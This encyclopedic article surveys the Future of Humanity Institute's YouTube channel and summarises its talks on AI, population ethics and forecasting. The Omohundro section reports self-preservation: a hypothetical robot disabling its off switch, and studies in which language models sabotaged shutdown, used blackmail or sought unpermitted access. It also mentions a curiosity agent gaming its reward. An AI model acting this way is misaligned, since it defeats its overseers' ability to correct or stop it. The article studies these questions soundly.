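# The Future of Humanity Institute's YouTube channel

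## The institute and what its channel contains

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, and directed it until it closed in 2024. Its early work leaned towards the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise human abilities. Its first major project, ENHANCE, was on this subject and was funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, dates the shift away from enhancement to around 2010 in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). By then the staff thought enhancement would matter less over the coming years than global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. Existential risk, meaning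 a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential, became the central topic. Bostrom had begun a book about it in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI also worked on what it called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, a large part of which it never spent. From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg largely agrees, though he concedes that FHI put too little effort into university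 politics. Both accounts come from the institute's side. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which others have since extended, also points to the controversy over an offensive email from the 1990s, for which Bostrom apologised in January 2023. The freeze had begun about three years earlier, so the controversy cannot have started the trouble, but it is unclear whether it affected the decision on contracts.

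### The size and order of the channel

FHI opened its YouTube account, FHIOxford, on 6 March 2009, according to Rice's timeline. The channel's display name was Future of Humanity Institute in May 2026, and a copy of its video list from that month contains 88 videos with a total running time of 62 hours and 40 minutes. No dated subscriber or view counts are available for the channel or its videos, so the size of its audience is unknown.

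The list has no upload dates, but it appears to run from newest to oldest, so the dates in this table are estimates based on each video's position. The titles that include a date follow that order: 4 January 2020, 19 September 2019, then November 2014. Two undated titles also fit. Both videos are on the site of the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding. The School's *A little talk about the future* (2013) dates that video, a summer-school lecture by the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong, to 1 August 2013, and the School dates "A Future of Radical Abundance" to 5 September 2013. On FHIOxford, the September video is directly above the August one and directly below four talks from a conference held later that September.

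| Part of the list, oldest first | Approximate dates | Videos | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable reading, interview, mission statement | from 2009 | 7 | 1 h 5 min |
| Conferences and seminars | to September 2013 | 37 | 27 h 34 min |
| Public talks, film clips, population ethics workshop | late 2013 to November 2014 | 18 | 10 h 32 min |
| Lectures and short talks | around 2015 | 10 | 7 h 18 min |
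| Scattered talks | to January 2020 | 4 | 2 h 20 min |
| Mostly webinars on AI policy and economics | from 2020 | 12 | 13 h 51 min |

A list from 2026 shows only the videos that were public that year, and FHI replaced some of its uploads. One video is titled "Anthropic Decision Theory (sound improved)", and FHI planned to re-upload its 2012 conference talks because the opening credits gave the wrong year. A video's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that FHI never posted it.

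### The dragon fable and the years to 2013

The four oldest entries, 40 minutes in all, are a reading of "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which Bostrom published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005. In the story, a dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and later more. Every attempt to kill it fails, and the kingdom adapts. Officials build a railway to deliver the victims on time, and wise men say that being eaten is natural and gives life its meaning. Some engineers then work out that a missile could pierce the dragon's scales, but they have to win a long public argument before anyone will let them build it. When the dragon dies, the king realises how many people died because of the delay.

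The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that making peace with ageing was sensible while nobody could do anything about it, but becomes harmful once medicine might slow it down, because people die with each year of delay. The allegory is persuasive partly because nobody would miss a dragon. A reader who fears that much longer lives would bring crowding, or rulers who never retire, sees real drawbacks to ending ageing, and the story gives such doubts mostly to its foolish characters. The story has still been widely adapted. Sandberg mentions music, artworks and several cartoon versions, and FHIOxford has a ten-minute animated version from about 2013 as well as the reading.

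A two-part interview with Bostrom on life on Mars and a nearly eleven-minute account of FHI's mission come next. In his essay "Where Are They?" (2008), Bostrom explains why he hopes the search for life on Mars finds nothing. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so at least one step between dead matter and a spacefaring species must be extremely unlikely. If life had arisen independently on Mars, its origin would probably not be that step. The unlikely step would then be more likely to lie ahead of humanity, for instance in a tendency of advanced civilisations to destroy themselves. All seven of these oldest videos run for less than eleven minutes. YouTube limited most accounts to about ten minutes per video then, which probably explains why the fable is split into four parts.

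The next 37 videos, up to September 2013, make up more than 40% of the channel's running time. The best-known speakers appeared at three conferences. Two were FHI's Winter Intelligence Conferences on intelligence and AI, held in Oxford in January 2011 and December 2012. The third was Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, which FHI hosted in September 2013. Much of the discussion at these conferences was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do.

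Seminars on many subjects appear between the conference talks. Eric Drexler speaks twice on nanotechnology, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung discusses maps of the brain's wiring, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković discusses the search for life beyond Earth. Several recordings concern whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain's functional structure as software.

Videos about enhancement kept appearing on the channel for longer than Sandberg's chronology would suggest. Five titles contain the word in some form, and the newest, "Cyborg Justice: Enhancement and Punishment", dates from late 2013 or early 2014. By then the subject had been in decline at FHI for about three years, though Sandberg kept working on it.

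### Film clips and population ethics in 2014

In four clips from 2014, Bostrom discusses *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind is uploaded to a computer. The clips' titles call Bostrom an "Oxford professor". *The viability of Transcendence*, a post on Oxford University Press' blog, includes the same four clips and introduces him as the author of the press's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. The clips look like publicity for the book. They cover whether anyone could upload Depp's brain, how soon machine intelligence might come, whether there would be any warning before superintelligence, and how one might build a machine intelligence. Together they last under nine minutes, and no newer title on the channel refers to Bostrom. *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a best-seller, but the channel has no lecture by him about it.

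In November 2014 FHI recorded a workshop on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The workshop was part of a project called Population Ethics: Theory and Practice, which FHI organised with support from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. The channel has six recordings from it, totalling just under three hours. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a five-minute introduction. Toby Ord of FHI asks whether the world has too many people or too few, and Theron Pummer speaks on the practical importance of population ethics. Theo Vos covers the history and principles of the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the health lost worldwide to illness and early death. Roger Martin's talk, judging by its title, connects population ethics to biophysics, and the economist David Donaldson discusses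 applications of population principles.

An example shows why these principles matter. Each person has a number for lifetime wellbeing, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. World A has 10 people at level 10, and world B has 1,000 people at level 0.2.

- The total view adds the numbers up. A scores 100 and B scores 200, so B is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called results of this kind the repugnant conclusion.
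- The average view divides by the number of people, and A wins by 10 to 0.2. It also implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse whenever that person is slightly less happy than the average.
- Critical-level views, which Donaldson developed with Charles Blackorby and Walter Bossert, subtract a fixed amount *c* for each person before adding up. With *c* = 1, A scores 90 and B scores −800. The price is that adding someone whose life is worth living, but falls below *c*, counts as a loss.

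The choice between such views bears directly on FHI's main subject. On the total view, human extinction is terrible mostly because of the good lives it would prevent. Someone who gives no weight to people who might never exist would still consider extinction a catastrophe for those alive at the time, but a much smaller loss.

### From the lectures of 2015 to the last upload

The main items from around 2015 are six lectures totalling nearly six hours, most of them on existential risk and reasoning about the far future. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gives three. Sandberg's lecture is about observer selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because only situations containing observers can be observed. At about that time, FHI advertised a lecture series called "Big Picture Thinking", on where humanity is headed over long timescales and what that means for decisions today. These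 are probably the same lectures, because their subjects match, but this is unconfirmed.

Between the 2015 lectures and an online talk that Armstrong gave in September 2019, the channel has only two videos: a talk by the economist Robin Hanson on his book *The Age of Em* and a six-minute demonstration of an AI control problem. FHI was growing fastest in these years. It won its two largest grants, started a programme for young researchers and filled its offices, but hardly any of this appeared on the channel.

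The channel became more active in 2020 because of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as an FHI programme in 2017. Eleven of the twelve newest videos are talks and discussions on AI policy, economics and related politics, with guests such as the economists Daron Acemoğlu and Joseph Stiglitz. These eleven average 73 minutes and account for more than a fifth of the channel's running time. The other is a short talk by Armstrong, whose name is in more of the channel's video titles than any other FHI researcher's.

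The newest video is "Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity", by Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova. Its upload date is unknown, but the uploads probably ended by September 2021, when GovAI left the university and became independent, because many of the late videos were of GovAI's own events. If so, the channel had been inactive for at least two and a half years when FHI closed.

### Who filmed the talks, and what went elsewhere

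FHI relied on helpers for its conference recordings. A forum thread from 2013, *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, lists five talks that FHI had released from the December 2012 conference, by Armstrong, Sandberg, Miles Brundage, Steve Omohundro and Carl Shulman. All five are still on the channel. In the thread, FHI praised the work of someone it called Adam, almost certainly Adam Ford, since another commenter found the same talks on Ford's own channel. Readers of the thread noticed at once that the five talks were only a fraction of the programme. It is not known who chose them or what happened to the rest. FHI said at the time that it expected to hold the conference every two years, but the 2012 meeting was the last under that name.

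The *Videos* page for the September 2013 conference, Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, credits Kristian Rönn with recording and editing. It directs viewers to two channels, FHI's and that of EUCog, a European research network on artificial cognitive systems. FHI's channel, FHIOxford, has the keynotes by Stuart Russell, Theodore Berger, Murray Shanahan and Daniel Dennett. Those by Luciano Floridi, Michael Wheeler and Selmer Bringsjord are not listed there and were presumably uploaded to EUCog's channel. Only slides are available for an eighth keynote, by Jean-Christophe Baillie.

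Some gaps are more surprising. Bostrom gave a talk in 2011 called "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", which an online notice at the time mentioned together with a talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's talk is on the channel, but no video there has Bostrom's title. The closest match is an hour-long "Q&A on Existential risk and AI" with Bostrom from about the same period, which may come from the same event. The list also has no videos from FHI's large July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, although FHI announced on the conference's website in May 2009, two months after opening the YouTube account, that videos were online.

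Other Oxford websites host some of the recordings missing from FHIOxford. University of Oxford's *Showcase* (2008) is a twelve-minute film about FHI. The university put it on its podcast site in December 2008, before FHIOxford existed. The same site has a page of Bostrom's talks, University of Oxford's *Nick Bostrom*, which includes his introduction to the 2008 conference and a recording about *Superintelligence* from February 2015. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* page lists 16 videos, and only three share a title with anything on FHIOxford. The other thirteen include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lecture.

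Judging by the titles, the channel also has nothing from the biosafety team, which advised on the pandemic, and nothing on *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's widely read book on existential risk. FHI seems never to have treated the channel as an important outlet. Sandberg's history of FHI has a chapter on outreach, which covers magazine articles, radio, museum exhibitions, festivals and web comics. He names two YouTube channels that animated FHI papers, Rational Animations and Kurzgesagt, but does not mention FHIOxford.

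## Conference talks on artificial intelligence, 2011 to 2013

The three conferences mark FHI's turn towards artificial intelligence. According to Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, the first ran from 14 to 17 January 2011 at two Oxford colleges, and its broad questions were what holds our experiences together and what forms intelligence can take. Sandberg calls it FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, and adds that the participants could read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The second, AGI Impacts, was on 10 and 11 December 2012. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists it as starting straight after AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of researchers trying to build AGI, so those studying the risks met in the same city and week as the builders. Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence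 followed on 21 and 22 September 2013, with philosophers and computer scientists on the same programme.

There seem to be no published transcripts of the talks, and the speakers' papers and interviews are the best guide to what they argued.

### Demis Hassabis on learning from the brain

Demis Hassabis spoke on "Systems neuroscience and AGI" in January 2011, a few months after co-founding the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis was becoming chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations.

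Hassabis had given a talk on the same subject in San Francisco the previous August, which *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". In an interview just before the talk, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said he wanted to extract the brain's algorithms, meaning the procedures it uses to remember, recognise and plan. He cared much less about how neurons and chemicals carry them out, since silicon might run the same procedures quite differently. He therefore rejected whole brain emulation, which he thought was at least 50 years away, as a route to AGI. His main example of an unsolved problem was the step from perception to concepts. A program could learn to recognise shapes in a picture, but there was no good method for learning what a city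 is.

*Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, a set of four short essays that *Nature* published in February 2012, included opposing views from Hassabis and the roboticist Rodney Brooks on whether neuroscience could help researchers build AI. Hassabis argued that it could help in two ways. A discovery about the brain might suggest a new algorithm, and finding an existing algorithm in the brain would be evidence that it belongs in a general AI system. Brooks replied that researchers were modelling brains on computers and computers on brains, which was circular. The physiologist Dennis Bray pointed out that a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains hundreds of different proteins, which no line of code could represent. Bray's point is a good argument against copying the brain, which Hassabis did not plan to do.

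Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, had a better objection. Signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor, and Shashua thought the brain's layered, parallel design compensated for this. Computers don't have this limitation and can rely on huge memory and brute-force search. If he was right, even the brain's algorithms might solve problems that machines don't have. Later events partly support each side. Layered networks became the standard design in AI, but they needed far more data than children do.

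DeepMind's best example of borrowing from the brain is experience replay, which it used in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order becomes unstable and overwrites what it learned earlier. DQN therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples from the store. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) compares the store to a primitive hippocampus. The hippocampus records new events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest, while the cortex learns more slowly. The paper, which is DeepMind's own account, says that theories of this kind directly inspired the method. But Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992, three years before the best-known paper on the two memory systems. Neuroscience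 may instead have persuaded DeepMind to take the technique seriously, which would fit the second of Hassabis's two uses better than the first.

The same review gives a more general reason to study brains. The space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, very few of them work, and the brain is the only proof that any of them does. But the review describes biology as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and DeepMind used non-biological methods when they worked. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from February 2024, Patel asked how human thinking differs from this, and Hassabis answered that our brains are not built for that kind of search. He estimated that a traditional chess program examines millions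 of positions per move, DeepMind's programs tens of thousands, and a grandmaster a few hundred.

Language models are a bigger problem for the 2011 programme. Hassabis told Patel that five years earlier he would have expected AI to need another breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, before it could form abstract concepts. Large models trained mostly on text learned them anyway. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called the success of transformers, the type of network behind these models, probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. So scaling up models largely solved the problem he had singled out in 2010. Transformers do rely on a mechanism called attention, which Hassabis counts among the ideas that neuroscience inspired "in a soft way". But the mechanism only loosely resembles attention in animals, and it is hard to say how much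 credit neuroscience deserves.

Daniel Dennett took up the comparison from the other direction in his 2013 keynote, which the page for Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence lists as "If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?" He had given one answer earlier that year in "The Normal Well-Tempered Mind", an interview on the website Edge. Ordinary computers are hierarchies in which each part carries out its instructions. Neurons descend from free-living cells and have to keep themselves alive, so Dennett suspected that they compete for influence and that the brain's order emerges from this competition. He still thought of the brain as a kind of computer. If he was right about the competition, though, some of what Hassabis set aside as mere implementation could affect which algorithms a brain runs.

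### Jürgen Schmidhuber on curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke at the 2011 conference on "Universal AI and a Formal Theory of Fun". "Universal AI" probably refers to a theory that Marcus Hutter developed in Schmidhuber's research group in Switzerland. Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable world consistent with its observations, gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation never finishes.

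The second half concerns what an agent should do when nobody is rewarding it. Schmidhuber's answer, in his paper "Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation" (2010), is that it should look for data that it can learn to compress. To compress data is to find a shorter description from which one can recover the whole. Let *h* be everything the agent has observed so far, and let C(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it needs to store *h* using a model *p*. When the agent replaces its old model with a better one, it receives

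`reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)`

Both terms use the same observations, so the reward measures only the improvement in the model. The bit count has to include the bits needed to describe the model. Otherwise the agent could store all the data in the model and appear to save an enormous number of bits.

Suppose the agent has watched 1,000 coin flips, 900 of which landed heads. Under its starting model, in which the coin is fair, encoding the flips takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. Under a model with a 90% probability of heads, it takes only about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 to record the new setting.

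| What the agent watches | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Biased coin, while it discovers the bias | 1,000 | 479 | 521 |
| The same flips, once it knows the bias | 479 | 479 | 0 |

The fair coin stays unpredictable forever, but its flips have no pattern, so the agent can't compress them. The agent gets a reward from the biased coin only once, because it has then learned everything there is to learn from those flips and has to look elsewhere.

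Rewarding an agent for compression progress is better than rewarding it for surprise, because an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck watching random noise. In "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television with unpredictable pictures in a virtual maze, and an agent rewarded for its prediction errors became much slower at exploring the maze. Compression progress avoids this problem in theory, but it is hard to measure for a large network.

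Schmidhuber thinks the formula is more than a way of exploring mazes, and that it also explains why people enjoy jokes, music and science, all of which let them discover a regularity they had missed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also spoke at the 2011 conference, doubted that an AI with this goal would do anything so worthwhile. In "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" (2011), he suggests that it would build devices that encrypt very regular data and later reveal the key. A thousand encrypted zeros look like noise and take 1,000 bits to store. Once a 128-bit key is revealed, they take perhaps 150 bits, including the key. Each device therefore gives the AI a reward of about 850 bits, and the AI can go on building them. The objection seems right about a powerful AI with no other goal. It matters less for a learning program with little control over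 its surroundings, and Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to ordinary external rewards in his paper.

### Steve Omohundro on self-preservation

Yudkowsky's example involves an odd goal, but computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that ordinary goals are dangerous too. His talk "Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good", given at the December 2012 conference, shares its title with a paper he published in 2014. He had already made the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008).

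Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. When nervous visitors ask whether it is safe, its builders answer that they can always unplug it. But an unplugged robot wins no games. Suppose it expects 1,000 more wins if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow morning. If it ignores the threat, it can expect 900 wins. If it takes time off to disable the switch, and so wins 10 fewer games, it can expect 990. A robot that picks the option with more expected wins will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no instruction to survive.

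By similar reasoning, the robot has reason to acquire more computing power, which would let it search further ahead, and to copy itself, since the copies could play more games. It would also resist anyone who tried to change its goal to winning at draughts, for example, because it would then win less chess. Hardly any of this argument depends on chess, so Omohundro concluded that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers took great care. He proposed starting with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove are safe, and using those to help build more capable ones. Such a proof is only as reliable as its description of the world, which is a serious weakness for a machine that deals with people.

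The main objection is that the argument describes a perfect maximiser with an open-ended goal, which real systems need not be. A program built to win only the current game would gain little from a second computer, and many programs have no representation of their own off switch. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, gave part of Omohundro's claim a mathematical basis. It proved that in many simple environments, for most possible goals, the best strategy is to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on. But engineers do not pick a system's goals at random, so a result about most possible goals does not show what training will produce.

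A designer can also change the robot's incentives. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose a planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the owner, who knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of −5, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, for an expected value of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, but only as long as it remains uncertain and the owner judges well.

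When Omohundro spoke, there were no systems on which to test any of this, but by 2025 there were. In "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made this less common but did not always stop it. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company that was about to replace them, and models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. In tests, some 2026 models often try to get access that nobody has given them, while others rarely do.

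These results make it hard to dismiss Omohundro's argument as science fiction, but they do not confirm his explanation. The scenarios were artificial, and a model trained on human writing may imitate characters who try to stay alive. Training that rewards finished tasks could also teach a model to work around obstacles, including an off switch, even if the model has no long-term plan. Good behaviour in a test is not fully reassuring either, because newer models often identify a scenario as a possible test.

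### Stuart Russell on the best use of a limited machine

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a keynote called "Rationality and Intelligence" in September 2013. He had used the title for a paper in the 1990s, and he updated the paper for the volume that came out of the conference. The question is what AI researchers should be trying to build. A common answer was a perfectly rational agent, one that always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. Write *f* for a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, E for the environment, U for the measure of success, and V for the expected score. Perfect rationality then means following

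`f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E, U)`

where "argmax" picks out the *f* with the highest score. The trouble is that thinking takes time. In chess the best move follows from the rules, but no computer can work through all the possible games. A program that would find the move after a billion years is no help to a player whose clock is running.

Russell's alternative is bounded optimality. Let M be a particular machine, L_M the set of programs that can run on it, and Agent(*l*, M) the behaviour that results from running program *l* on M. The target becomes

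`l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)`

The search is now over programs, so the score already includes any loss from thinking too long. A solution always exists if the machine has a finite number of possible programs, whereas it may be impossible for any machine to behave like *f*_opt.

With Devika Subramanian, Russell had analyzed a machine that sorts letters arriving on a belt. In an invented example, a letter arrives every two seconds. A quick program reads an address in one second and gets 90% right, and a careful one takes three seconds and gets 99% right. Used alone, the careful program handles only two letters in three, so it sorts 66% of all the letters correctly, compared with 90% for the quick one. If letters can wait briefly in a queue, a program that alternates between the two methods keeps up and gets 94.5% right. A program that could identify hard-to-read addresses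 would do better still.

Under bounded optimality, finding the best program can be harder than solving the original problem. The best program also depends on the exact machine, so a faster processor may call for a different one. Russell and Subramanian addressed this dependence by relaxing the standard. A program qualifies if it does as well as the best one when it runs on a machine faster by some constant factor, however complex the environment becomes. The definition is still more useful to an engineer than AIXI, which assumes unlimited computation. It may also describe people better, since a chess player who relies on a good rule of thumb under time pressure is not being irrational.

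Both of Russell's formulas take U as given. If U leaves out something that people care about, a better program may only do more damage, and Russell made this the central problem of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Yudkowsky was already working on it in his two talks on Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. In his 2011 paper, he argues that human values have many parts and that losing one could ruin the rest. An AI that understood pleasure but not boredom might give everyone the same perfect experience for ever. Miles Brundage doubted that better goals would be enough. In a 2014 paper that grew out of his 2012 talk, "Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics", he argues that moral philosophers disagree, that a computer cannot foresee all the consequences of its actions, and that even a machine with sound ethics would not guarantee good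 results for society, which also depend on who uses such machines and how. Yudkowsky could accept most of this and reply that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would leave society no chance to correct them. *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* also lists Carl Shulman's talk "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones".

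## Talks by the institute's own researchers

FHI's own researchers covered a wider range of subjects than the conference guests, who mostly discussed how to build intelligent machines and what such machines might do. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, based three of his talks on his papers about when human-level AI will arrive, how to decide without knowing one's own place in the world, and why nobody has seen any aliens. The channel also has two short videos on controlling AI, "Thinking inside the box: using and controlling an Oracle AI" and "AI Toy Control Problem".

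### Predicting human-level AI

Armstrong gave the talk "Predicting AI... or failing to" at the December 2012 conference and later spoke on the subject in Shanghai. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether people who predict when human-level AI will arrive show any skill at it. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 AI predictions dating back to 1950 for the Singularity Institute, an AI risk group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

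Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using rules he set out in *AI timeline prediction data*. For a range he took the midpoint, so "between 2030 and 2050" would become 2040. If someone gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. For a survey he used the median answer. One of the 95 was his own guess from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

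The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). (The paper's summary rounds this to 15 to 25 years.) A date in that range is convenient for predictors because it makes their work sound important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, when it might still save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

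They also reported that experts did no better than anyone else. Of 62 experts, 21 chose the 16-to-25-year range, and so did 13 of 33 non-experts. This result, the paper's most quotable, came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, and had counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. An AI researcher who gave a technical argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Jürgen Schmidhuber and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and MIRI added a warning to the paper in October 2017.

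Armstrong then redid the comparison with people sorted by occupation, using an edited version of the data and a slightly wider range of years.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Predictions differ by occupation. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and doubtful entries. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that either group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and the two groups had only 13 and 16 members.

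Sotala argued that the paper's broader conclusion holds, since experts still contradict each other and many old predictions have failed. Psychologists have also found that experts judge best when they make the same kind of judgement many times and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had been able to do this. In the paper's data, the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern of dates to the rest. This comparison is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failures with all predictions is not the same as comparing old predictions with new ones. A prediction can only have failed already if its date was early enough.

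Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", familiar work whose duration a manager can estimate, from "insight", new ideas that nobody can schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Because it was so old, they thought a proof was probably not close. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, now surveys a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets a high bar for AGI, requiring a commercial system to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree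 before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found suspicious. They fall there partly because the question assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' even-odds date moves to about 2057, or 31 years away. The panel was also more open about its uncertainty than most earlier predictors, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

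Unlike most of those predictors, the panel also answers short-term questions, so its members get some feedback. So far they have tended to be too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. AI also beat most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks in an earlier round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. These results are some reason to think 2050 is too late, though success on software tasks is a long way from outperforming professionals in every desk job.

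### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

"Anthropic Decision Theory" is about problems in which people don't know which of several possible observers they are. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks what such people should do rather than what they should believe. He revised the paper in 2017, and it appears among that year's technical reports in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*.

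His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty already knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because there are three wakings she can't tell apart and only one of them follows heads. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. Heads would come up in half of the runs but account for a third of the wakings, so repeating the experiment doesn't settle which answer is right.

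Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, everyone agrees that the chance of tails is 1/2, so she can decide then how much her later selves should pay. They can't tell their situations apart and will all make the same choice. Let the price be *x* pounds. If she cares about her total winnings, she loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails, so the expected value is

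`½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2`

This is positive when *x* is below 2/3. If she cares about the average per waking, the two gains on tails count as one, and the expected value is

`½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x`

She should then pay no more than 1/2. At a price of 60p, the two versions of Beauty disagree about the same coupon:

| What she values | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
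| Total winnings | −60p | +80p | +10p |
| Average per waking | −60p | +40p | −10p |

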